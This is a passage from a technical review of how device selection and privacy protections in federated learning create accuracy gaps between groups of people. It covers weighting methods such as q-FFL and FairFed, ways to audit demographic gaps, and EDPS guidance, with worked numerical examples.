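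Morishita tested these methods on synthetic clients with logistic regression, a simple model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and so could calculate the best model for the whole population and compare the others with it.

| Method | Result on the target population |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | Loss levelled off well above the minimum |
| Correcting participation only | Lower loss than FedAvg, but worse as enrolment became more biased |
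| FedIPW | Stayed close to a version that knew the true probabilities |
| Calibration with exact totals | Closed much of the gap left by correcting participation only |
| Calibration with slightly wrong totals | Still better than correcting participation only |
| Calibration with very wrong totals | Unreliable |

In the two-group example, where B's true share of the population is 40%, calibration helps only if the census figure for B is between 25% and 55%, and outside that range it does harm. At 30%, the optimum is 3, which is still better than the 2.5 from correcting participation alone. At 25%, calibration brings no improvement, and at 10% the optimum is 1, which is worse than leaving enrolment uncorrected.

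These experiments confirm the theory, but their setup favoured the method. The server could observe the traits that determined who enrolled, and those traits also determined much of the difference between clients' data. Nobody knows how much of the difference such traits would explain on real phones. Morishita also measured loss only for the whole population, not for separate groups.

### Weighting by loss

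In 2019, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, started from the problem that a server may not know whom its model will serve. They imagined a server that trains mostly on expensive phones, popular with software engineers, when most of the model's eventual users are other people. Their solution was to prepare for the worst mix. If $L_k(w)$ is the loss of model $w$ on data source $k$, which they call a domain, training solves

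$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w),$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1 and $\Lambda$ is the set of mixes the server considers possible. If every mix is possible, the worst one puts all the weight on the domain with the highest loss. Training therefore minimises the loss of the worst-served domain.

The algorithm alternates between adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss and updating the weights. In each weight update, it raises each $\lambda_k$ in proportion to that domain's loss, then adjusts the weights so that they again add up to 1. In the two-group example, the uncorrected model at 2.1 has a loss of 4.4 for A and 62.3 for B. With a step size of 0.001, one weight update raises B's weight from 21% to 24%. The process ends when the model reaches 5, where both groups have a loss of 25.

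A server with partial knowledge of the population can restrict the mixes it considers. If B is known to make up 30% to 45% of the population, the solution is 4.5. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also treats the true mix of clients as unknown and possibly different from their shares of the training examples.

Mohri and colleagues tested their method on census data from 32,561 people, 413 of whom had doctorates. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. With standard training, it was right for 69.6% of people with doctorates and 82.2% of everyone else. The new method raised accuracy for people with doctorates to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else to 80.2%. The group that gained is not one usually considered disadvantaged.

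Li and colleagues proposed a less extreme objective the same year. Their method, q-FFL, minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1},$$

where $F_k$ is client $k$'s loss and $p_k$ is its ordinary weight, such as its share of the examples. The gradient of each term is $p_k F_k^q \nabla F_k$, so q-FFL multiplies a client's usual influence by its loss raised to the power $q$. At $q = 0$, nothing changes. As $q$ grows, the method approaches that of Mohri and colleagues.

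Suppose everyone takes part equally and the model is at 4, where A's loss is 16 and B's is 36. With $q = 1$, A's weight is 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 and B's is 0.4 × 36 = 14.4, so B's share of the weight rises from 40% to 60%. With $q = 2$, it would rise to 77%. As the model moves towards B, B's loss falls and its extra weight shrinks. Training with $q = 1$ settles at about 4.7.

q-FFL can be practical on phones because each one needs only its own loss. Li and colleagues' algorithm, q-FedAvg, has each phone measure the current model's loss, train as usual and scale its update accordingly. It also returns one extra number that the server uses to choose a suitable step size. The table compares q-FFL with $q = 0$, which is ordinary training.

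| Dataset | $q$ | Average accuracy, $q=0$ | Average accuracy, q-FFL | Worst 10% of devices, $q=0$ | Worst 10% of devices, q-FFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% | 87.7% | 43.0% | 69.9% |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1% | 66.5% | 15.9% | 23.0% |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 39.7% | 42.1% |

Accuracy rose for the worst-served devices on all four datasets, and average accuracy changed little. However, the chosen values of $q$ ranged from 0.001 to 5, so a developer has to train several models to find a suitable value. Li and colleagues also tried giving all devices equal weight. This often made accuracy more even on the training data but less even on the test data, perhaps because the model overfitted devices with very few examples.

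### Selection and loss weights together

The table gives the optimum under each kind of weight in the two-group example. The q-FFL rows use $q = 1$.

| Weights | Optimum | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 4.4 | 62.3 |
| Inclusion, participation only | 2.5 | 6.3 | 56.3 |
| Inclusion, full correction | 4.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| q-FFL | 3.9 | 15.3 | 37.0 |
| Full inclusion correction and q-FFL | 4.7 | 21.7 | 28.5 |
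| Agnostic federated learning | 5.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

q-FFL almost restores the optimum of 4 without any information about who is missing, but this is a coincidence. If B were 10% of the population and everyone took part equally, the population's optimum would be 1, and q-FFL would move the model to 3.2 even though nobody was missing. Loss weights pull towards whichever group has the higher loss, whether or not selection caused the difference.

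Full inclusion correction recovers the lowest average loss for the population but leaves B's loss more than twice A's. A developer who wants a representative model and extra help for the worst-served group could combine the two kinds of weight, as in the fifth row.

Loss weights cannot help a group that is absent from training. If nobody in B enrols, A is the worst-served group the server can observe, and both loss-based methods choose 0, where B's loss is 100. The problem is milder when a group participates occasionally. In the Peking University team's simulation, q-FedAvg did less to even out accuracy when phones' availability followed real logs than when phones were always available.

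### High loss does not always mean poor service

Some data are harder to predict than others. Suppose errors in A's labels add 50 to its loss whatever the model predicts. A's best value is still 0 and B's is still 10, so the population's optimum remains 4, but A now appears to be the worst-served group. With everyone taking part equally, q-FFL with $q = 1$ settles at 3.3 instead of 4.7. Agnostic federated learning settles at 2.5 instead of 5, which raises B's loss to 56 because A's labels are unreliable.

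Li and colleagues did not test q-FFL on clients with noisy data, so their results do not show how often this happens. Mohri and colleagues' language experiment shows the effect of differences in difficulty. They combined film dialogue with longer sentences from written documents and compared perplexity, where lower is better.

| Training method | Documents | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each kind of text | 84.0 | 61.0 |
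| Standard training on both | 97.0 | 62.5 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 86.3 | 78.5 |

The agnostic method made perplexity much more even between documents and conversation. But some of the original difference was unavoidable, because documents are harder to predict even for a model trained only on documents. Compared with separate models trained on each type of text, the agnostic model was less even than the standard one. Its perplexity was 3% higher than the separate model's for documents and 29% higher for conversation, while the standard model's was 15% higher for documents and 2% higher for conversation.

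A developer could weight each group by how much the shared model's loss on that group exceeds the loss of a model trained only for that group. This requires enough data from each group to train such a model, and the groups left out by device selection are the least likely to provide enough.

Small datasets are also a problem for the agnostic method. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the method's theoretical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone typically has only a few hundred. The paper therefore pools many clients into each domain, as Mohri and colleagues had recommended. They suggested domains such as users' native language or the app in which they type. At the scale of a phone keyboard, the method therefore needs some information about who each client is.

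### Targeting demographic groups directly

q-FFL and the agnostic method target gaps between sexes or racial groups only when those groups happen to match the clients or domains. Later researchers changed the objective to target such gaps directly. *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) applied the worst-case idea to demographic groups instead of participants. A client could hold data from several groups, and the server gave more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

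Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021) objected in *FairFed* that such methods require each client to report the model's performance on each of its groups to the server. FairFed mainly tracks the equal opportunity difference, which is the disadvantaged group's true positive rate (the share of people who should get a positive prediction and do) minus the advantaged group's.

In each round, FairFed works as follows.

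1. Each client trains the model using its own method of reducing bias, such as reweighting its examples.
2. Each client measures the gap $F_k$ in the shared model's predictions on its own data. Secure aggregation combines statistics from all clients into the overall gap, $F$, without revealing any one client's figures.
3. Each client computes how far its own gap is from the overall one, $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$, and changes its weight $\omega_k$ to

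$$\omega_k - \beta\left(\Delta_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $\beta$ controls the size of the change.

4. The server averages the clients' models using the new weights, rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose three clients have equal weights and gaps of −0.12, −0.08 and −0.40. These differ from the overall gap of −0.10 by 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30. With $\beta = 1$, the third client's weight falls from 33% to 15%, and the other two rise to 43% each.

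FairFed favours clients whose gap is typical, even if that gap is large. If the third client had no gap, its difference of 0.10 would still be the largest of the three, and it would lose weight. The method relies on clients to reduce bias themselves, and mainly stops unusual clients from undoing that work.

Ezzeldin and colleagues tested FairFed on four datasets. Adult contains census records, and COMPAS contains records used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The researchers split both into clients with very uneven mixes of groups. The other two datasets divide naturally into clients. In one, the clients are the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, with nearly 1.7 million people in total. In the other, they are three groups of hospital nursing staff who wore sensors that measured signs of stress. The table gives accuracy and, in percentage points, the equal opportunity difference.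 The FairFed columns are for the version in which clients reweight their own examples.

| Dataset and groups | FedAvg: accuracy | Gap | Best local method with FedAvg: gap | FairFed: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 83.5% | −17.4 | +5.2 | 83.0% | −1.7 |
| COMPAS, white or non-white | 67.4% | −6.5 | −5.5 | 67.2% | −5.7 |
| US states, white or non-white | 80.0% | −6.2 | −6.6 | 79.9% | −5.0 |
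| Nursing staff, by sex | 56.7% | −19.9 | −6.4 | 55.6% | +0.4 |

FairFed almost closed the gap on Adult but did little on COMPAS, where local methods alone did about as well. In the US test, which is the most realistic, it reduced the gap by about a fifth. The nursing result is the least meaningful, although it looks the best, because about 53% of the records show no unusual stress. A model that always predicted "not stressed" would therefore be nearly as accurate as FairFed's and have no gap.

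FairFed suits institutions better than phones. A phone with one owner usually has data from only one group, so it cannot measure a gap between groups. FairFed then uses the difference between the phone's accuracy and the average accuracy instead. A phone with unusually low accuracy would therefore lose weight, whereas q-FFL would give it more.

Later methods let the developer set a fairness target. Astral, introduced in *Bias Mitigation in Federated Learning for Edge Computing* (2024), searches for the weights that maximize accuracy while keeping bias below a chosen limit. It can handle several attributes at once, such as race and sex. In tests on seven datasets with three measures of bias, it outperformed earlier methods on both bias and accuracy. *FedFACT* (2025) also lets the developer control the level of group fairness, with theoretical guarantees.

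These methods equalise outcomes among the people whose data is used in training. If a group's enrolled members resemble other groups more than its missing members do, a model can meet its fairness target in training but miss it across all its users.

Selialia and colleagues' method for noisy images weights types of object by both rarity and loss. A developer could try the same combination for groups of people, using inclusion probabilities instead of class probabilities.

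### What the server has to know

Federated learning is meant to keep personal data away from the server, but most of these methods need some information about the people whose data produced the updates.

| Method | Information about clients | Information about the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Group | Each group's share |
| FedIPW | Phone model, region, battery, connection and similar traits | Individual records of people who did not enrol |
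| FedIPW with calibration | The same traits, for enrolled clients | Totals, such as the share with old phones |
| FLOSS | Sign-up details and satisfaction | Sign-up details of users who do not respond |
| Agnostic federated learning, pooled clients | Domain, such as native language, and loss | None, or a range of possible mixes |
| q-FFL | Loss | None |
| FairFed | Sensitive attribute, such as race or sex | None |

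Device traits are easier to collect than race or income, and weighting updates by them is enough to correct a shortage of old phones. But in the European capital that Zanella and colleagues studied, device tier was only weakly linked to neighbourhood deprivation, so weighting by tier would do little to restore the mix of rich and poor areas. Records of when a phone charges and joins wi-fi can also be sensitive, because they show when its owner is probably at home or asleep.

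Some of this information can stay on the phone. If the server publishes a table or formula for the weights, the phone can look up its own weight and multiply its update by that weight before sending it. With q-FFL, the phone also scales its own update, and the server needs only the totals, so both methods work with secure aggregation. Keeping information on the phone is harder when estimating the participation probabilities, because the server has to learn about phones that did not take part.

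FairFed hides each client's group statistics from the server, but the client still needs to know which group each person belongs to. A hospital may have this in its records, but a phone usually would not, so the company would have to ask users. Those who declined to answer could differ from those who agreed.

Large weights also increase the noise needed for differential privacy, because the server must add enough to hide the client with the largest weight. In the two-group example, if the server aims to give every contributor the same protection in a round, weights of 2 and 5 nearly double the noise in the average compared with equal weights. If B's inclusion probability were 0.005, its weight of 200 would multiply the noise by about 60. The correction would therefore be least usable for the groups that selection almost entirely excludes.

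## Audits and literature reviews: can the gaps be measured?

Developers have to find a gap between groups before they can correct it, and federated learning makes this harder. The test data stay on the clients, so nobody can sort them by age or income and compare the results. Taik and colleagues add that the server usually has no access to protected attributes such as race, or to information about how a model's predictions later affect people.

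### Testing only the phones that can train

An operator can send a model to phones, which test it on their stored examples and report its accuracy. If a phone has to pass the same checks for testing as for training, the test leaves out the same people as the training did. Taik and colleagues call this kind of problem evaluation bias, meaning that the test conditions differ from those in which people use the model.

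Suppose an app has 1,000 users in a city and 1,000 in a rural area, and more of the rural users have phones that fail the checks.

| | City | Rural | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible phones | 900 | 400 | |
| Accuracy on eligible phones | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Excluded phones | 100 | 600 | |
| Accuracy on excluded phones | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Accuracy on all phones | 89% | 77.2% | 11.8 points |

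An audit of the eligible phones would find a gap of 2 points, about a sixth of the real one. It would also put average accuracy at 89.4% instead of the true 83.1%. The operator knew every phone's region, so missing group labels did not cause these errors.

Knowing how many phones are missing helps only a little. Without results from the excluded phones, the operator cannot rule out that the model is always wrong on them, or always right. Rural accuracy could then be anywhere from 35.2% to 95.2%, and city accuracy from 81% to 91%. The model could be anywhere from 56 points more accurate in the city to 14 points more accurate in the rural area.

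A better solution is to include phones that can't train the model when testing it. Running a model takes less memory than training it, a phone that already uses the model doesn't have to download it again, and the test produces only a few numbers. Most reasons for excluding a phone from training therefore don't apply to testing a model after its release. Wider testing matters because, in Google's search-suggestion project, clicks rose less among live users than tests on eligible phones had predicted.

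### What an operator can measure

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of phones that contribute, by phone model or region | Phones that rarely or never train | Whether their absence does any harm |
| Error by device tier | A gap between owners of cheap and expensive phones | Gaps by income or age |
| Clicks and corrections among live users | Poor results on phones that cannot train | People who have stopped using the feature |
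| Totals for each demographic group | A gap between those groups | People who do not state their group, and very small groups |

Contribution rates are the easiest to collect because the server already logs which phones send updates. A low contribution rate is a reason to test a group's accuracy, but it does not prove harm by itself. In Kim and colleagues' camera tests, accuracy on three older phones generally rose when images from those phones were left out of training.

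Error by device tier is a poor substitute for error by income if tier and income are only loosely related. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time for poorer users and 90% for everyone else, whatever phone they own. If poorer users own 30% of low-tier phones and 20% of high-tier ones, accuracy is 84% on low-tier phones and 86% on high-tier ones. The gap is 20 points by income but only 2 points by device tier. In the European capital that Zanella and colleagues studied, the share of owners living in deprived areas differed by at most 5 percentage points between any two tiers, so a 20-point gap between deprived and other areas would appear as a gap of at most 1 point between tiers.

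Data on live users include phones that never take part in training, but they depend on people continuing to use the feature. Kairouz and colleagues warn in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that a model that learns from people's interactions with a product may ignore or perpetuate poor experiences for some groups, and that privacy protections can make this hard to detect. If a keyboard's suggestions are useless in someone's dialect, that person may turn them off, and the average then improves because it covers only the remaining users.

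An operator can measure a demographic gap directly by asking users for, say, their age band and keeping the answer on the phone. Each phone prepares a list with two entries for every age band. It enters the model's error rate on that phone and the number 1 for its owner's band, and zeros for all the others. Secure aggregation adds up the lists from all phones, so the server receives only the totals and not anyone's age. If the error rates for people over 65 add up to 500 across 2,000 phones, their average error rate is 25%. Computing statistics across devices this way, without training a model, is called federated analytics.

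Hospitals can do the same with less effort because they often have patients' age and sex on record. But the choice of measure matters. *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (2020) tested four common measures of group fairness and found one unreliable in federated learning. It also points out that some methods of detecting bias assume the distribution of the training data is known, which is not the case in federated learning.

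Overall accuracy is especially weak evidence that no group is being harmed. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe an attack, EAB-FL, in which malicious clients send updates designed to make a model worse for one demographic group while keeping it useful overall. An operator who monitored only average accuracy could miss this attack, and could also miss a gap that nobody intended.

### Small groups and privacy limits

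A group total is less private when the group is small. The total for a group of one is that person's data. Larger groups can also expose someone, because subtracting the total for 500 people from the total for the same 500 plus one more reveals the extra person's result. Operators can protect people by withholding totals for groups below a minimum size, adding random noise to the totals, or doing both.

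Hiding one person takes the same amount of noise whether the group is large or small. Suppose the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each group's summed error rates. In a group of 100,000 people, that changes the average error rate by about 0.05 percentage points. In a group of 500, the change is about 10 points, so the operator could not reliably detect a gap of 5 points. The group would need about 2,500 people to bring the noise down to 2 points. Repeating the measurement and averaging the results would also reduce the noise, but each repetition reveals a little more about the same people.

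Groups shrink quickly as traits are combined. Ten regions, three device tiers and five age bands make 150 combinations, so 30,000 reports average 200 per combination. An operator can merge groups to reach the minimum size, but this can hide the gap. If a model is right 70% of the time for 200 people and 90% of the time for the 1,800 people merged with them, its accuracy for the merged group is 88%.

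### How privacy protection in training affects small groups

Differential privacy can also make the model itself worse for small groups. In federated training, the server or the phone clips (shrinks) any update whose size exceeds a limit, and the system then adds noise in proportion to that limit. Taik and colleagues, citing Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), say that this lowers accuracy most for under-represented groups, and that clients with small datasets or unusual data may suffer most from the noise.

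In the two-group example, if everyone takes part equally, the model settles at 4, between A's best value of 0 and B's of 10. Each A client's gradient then has a size of 8 and each B client's has a size of 12, because 4 is closer to A's best value. Clipping at 8 leaves A's updates unchanged but cuts B's by a third, so the two groups' updates no longer balance.

| Clipping limit | Where the model settles | A's loss | B's loss |
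|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 4.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 |

Large updates cause the harm, and a minority tends to have them because the shared model fits it less well. Raising the limit from 8 to 12 would remove the bias in this example but require 50% more noise.

Noise most obscures patterns that few people share. Suppose 1,000 phones report in a round, and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each parameter's total. If all the phones move a parameter by 0.1, the total is 100, so the noise hardly matters. If a dialect word appears on only ten phones and each moves the word's parameter by 0.1, the total is 1, and the noise is five times as large. Over 100 rounds, the dialect signal adds up to 100 and the noise to only about 50, because random errors partly cancel. Larger rounds also help. With 6,500 phones per round, the number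 Google used for its Japanese keyboard model, and the same share of dialect speakers, the signal in one round would be 6.5, which is larger than the noise.

Some of the harm also seems avoidable without group labels. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe global scaling, a method by Esipova and colleagues (2023) that shrinks all updates by a common factor instead of only the large ones. In the two-group example, multiplying every update by two-thirds would bring B's within the limit of 8 and leave the model at 4. But A's updates would also shrink, so the same noise would obscure more of the signal. In Esipova and colleagues' experiments, which did not use federated learning, the method reduced the uneven effect of privacy protection for all groups. Mukhtiar and colleagues caution that it does not remove bias from the data, so developers still need to check the results separately.

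Tighter privacy may reduce average performance only slightly in a large population. In Google's 2026 live test of English keyboard models, typing speed was about the same under a privacy guarantee three times as tight, although wider coverage may have helped. Google did not publish results for smaller groups.

Efforts to help small groups can weaken their privacy. Mukhtiar and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Chang and Shokri found that fair models increased privacy risks for disadvantaged subgroups. If a model has to perform equally well for a group with few examples, it may come close to memorising those examples.

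### What researchers count as fairness

Taik and colleagues' review shows how rarely researchers have measured gaps of this kind in realistic conditions. The team searched DBLP, a database of computer science papers, for papers published up to December 2024, using the keywords "federated learning" and either "bias" or a word beginning with "fair". It removed duplicates, papers that used "bias" in another sense, papers it could not access, and papers from predatory publishers. It then sorted the remaining 121 by hand according to how they defined fairness.

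| What the papers treat as fair | Share |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of demographic groups | 34.0% |
| Similar performance across clients, and related definitions | 28.0% |
| Rewards in proportion to each client's contribution | 21.6% |
| Equal or wider participation | 8.4% |
| Surveys and other papers | 8.0% |

More papers therefore study demographic groups than evenness across clients, which is the subject of about 34 papers at most. But most of the work on demographic groups concerns institutions, and the standard datasets many of the papers use don't include information about people's phones or connections. Only one of the methods for group fairness changed how the server selects clients, so almost none of this research tests whether selection creates gaps between groups. Across the review, fewer than 10% of papers tested their methods on data from the field the methods were meant for.

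Taik and colleagues argue that focusing on evenness across clients ignores the people behind each client and how errors affect them, and they list several kinds of harm.

- A model can work worse for some people, which they call a quality-of-service harm.
- It can deny people resources, as when a credit-scoring model learned little from their region.
- It can reinforce stereotypes.
- Privacy protection can reduce accuracy most for people with unusual data.
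- Defences against attackers can mistake an honest client with unusual data for a malicious one and exclude it.

One example is a group of banks that train a fraud detector together. The model could be equally accurate at every bank and still wrongly flag one group of customers more often than others. If each bank were also rewarded according to how much it improved the model, a bank serving a minority population could get less because its data differed from the majority's.

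Mukhtiar and colleagues include contribution-based rewards among the methods for fairness, and warn that treating all clients equally regardless of contribution makes it harder for a server to attract high-quality clients. Taik and colleagues accept that such rewards may be reasonable between companies with similar power, but object that elsewhere they penalize clients for having few resources or unusual data. They would class protection against free-riders as security rather than fairness. Their objection to rewards is stronger for hospitals than for phones, since a keyboard company normally gives every user the same model whether or not the user's phone helped to train it.

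The two reviews also recommend different things. Mukhtiar and colleagues mostly propose better algorithms, such as loss functions that include fairness and privacy noise that adapts to how training is going. Taik and colleagues want better datasets, attention to every stage from choosing the problem to releasing the model, and a role for affected people in defining fairness. The evidence on device selection supports Taik and colleagues' approach, because a new loss function cannot show how a model performs on phones that never report.

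Mukhtiar and colleagues' own comparison of 14 methods illustrates the problem. They label only two as concerned with group fairness, and one of those, EAB-FL, is an attack. They label six as aiming for even performance across clients, including Huang and colleagues' quota system, which actually evens out how often clients are selected. The current version of their review dates from February 2026, but they first published it at a 2025 conference, and the newest methods it compares are from 2024. Neither review therefore covers the more recent work on enrolment or real device tiers.

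Sara Bouchenak's research group, which developed the Astral method for limiting bias, approaches bias as a problem of discrimination. Its earlier *Survey of Bias Mitigation in Federated Learning* warns that differences between clients' data can introduce or worsen bias, and lists racial and sexist segregation, illegal actions and lost revenue as possible consequences. This approach is closer to Taik and colleagues' concern with harm than to comparing accuracy across clients, although lost revenue harms the operator. Benarba and Bouchenak published a longer survey, *Bias in Federated Learning*, in 2025.

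### What the European Data Protection Supervisor asks for

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In June 2025 it published *Federated Learning*, a report with Spain's data protection agency on the technique's benefits and risks. The report states that developers should ensure the final model is free of bias and stays that way. It is not an official policy position, and it gives no numerical limit for an acceptable gap.

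It recommends three measures against bias. Developers should check that sensors and data conversion work at each site, and that sites sample and scale their data consistently. Before training or updating the shared model, they should also monitor the distribution of each client's data and rebalance it locally until the participants are reasonably uniform.

The first two measures suit hospitals well, since differences in record-keeping may have contributed to the weaker results in Jacksonville. The third is harder to apply to phones, because a phone with one owner usually has data from only one demographic group, which leaves nothing to rebalance. Participants can also be similar to each other without resembling the people who are missing.

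EDPS also explains that data quality is harder to check in federated learning because nobody can compare one client's data directly with another's or examine the whole training set. It describes several indirect checks, including testing whether a client's data are statistically similar to other clients' data and whether the client's update improves the shared model.

These checks could work against under-represented groups. In the two-group example with unequal participation, suppose the model's value is currently 3. The best value for the phones that take part is 2.1, so an update from B that raises the value makes the average result on those phones worse, and the server might rate B's data as poor. But the best value for the whole population is 4, so the same update would have been an improvement. An operator that uses such checks would need a test set that represents everyone the model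 serves.

In November 2025, the EDPS published *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems*, which gives broader advice to EU institutions that develop, buy or use AI. The EDPS interprets the legal principle of fairness as requiring them to identify, measure and mitigate bias. It says training data should represent the population in which the system will be used. For example, a healthcare system trained mostly on data from urban hospitals may work less well in rural areas. The EDPS recommends regular bias audits, validation data that resemble real use, and comparisons of how important traits are distributed in the training data and in the data the system will process. It presents these as possible technical measures that do not replace a legal assessment of each system.

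The guidance recommends some techniques for correcting bias only where the organisation "has access to the training personal data", which the operator of a federated system normally does not. The operator could still collect totals for phone model, region and language from the phones that trained, and compare them with the same totals for all users. In the city and rural example, this would reveal a shortage of rural phones. But even if the operator reweighted the eligible phones until the regions matched exactly, an audit on those phones would still report a gap of 2 points instead of 11.8.
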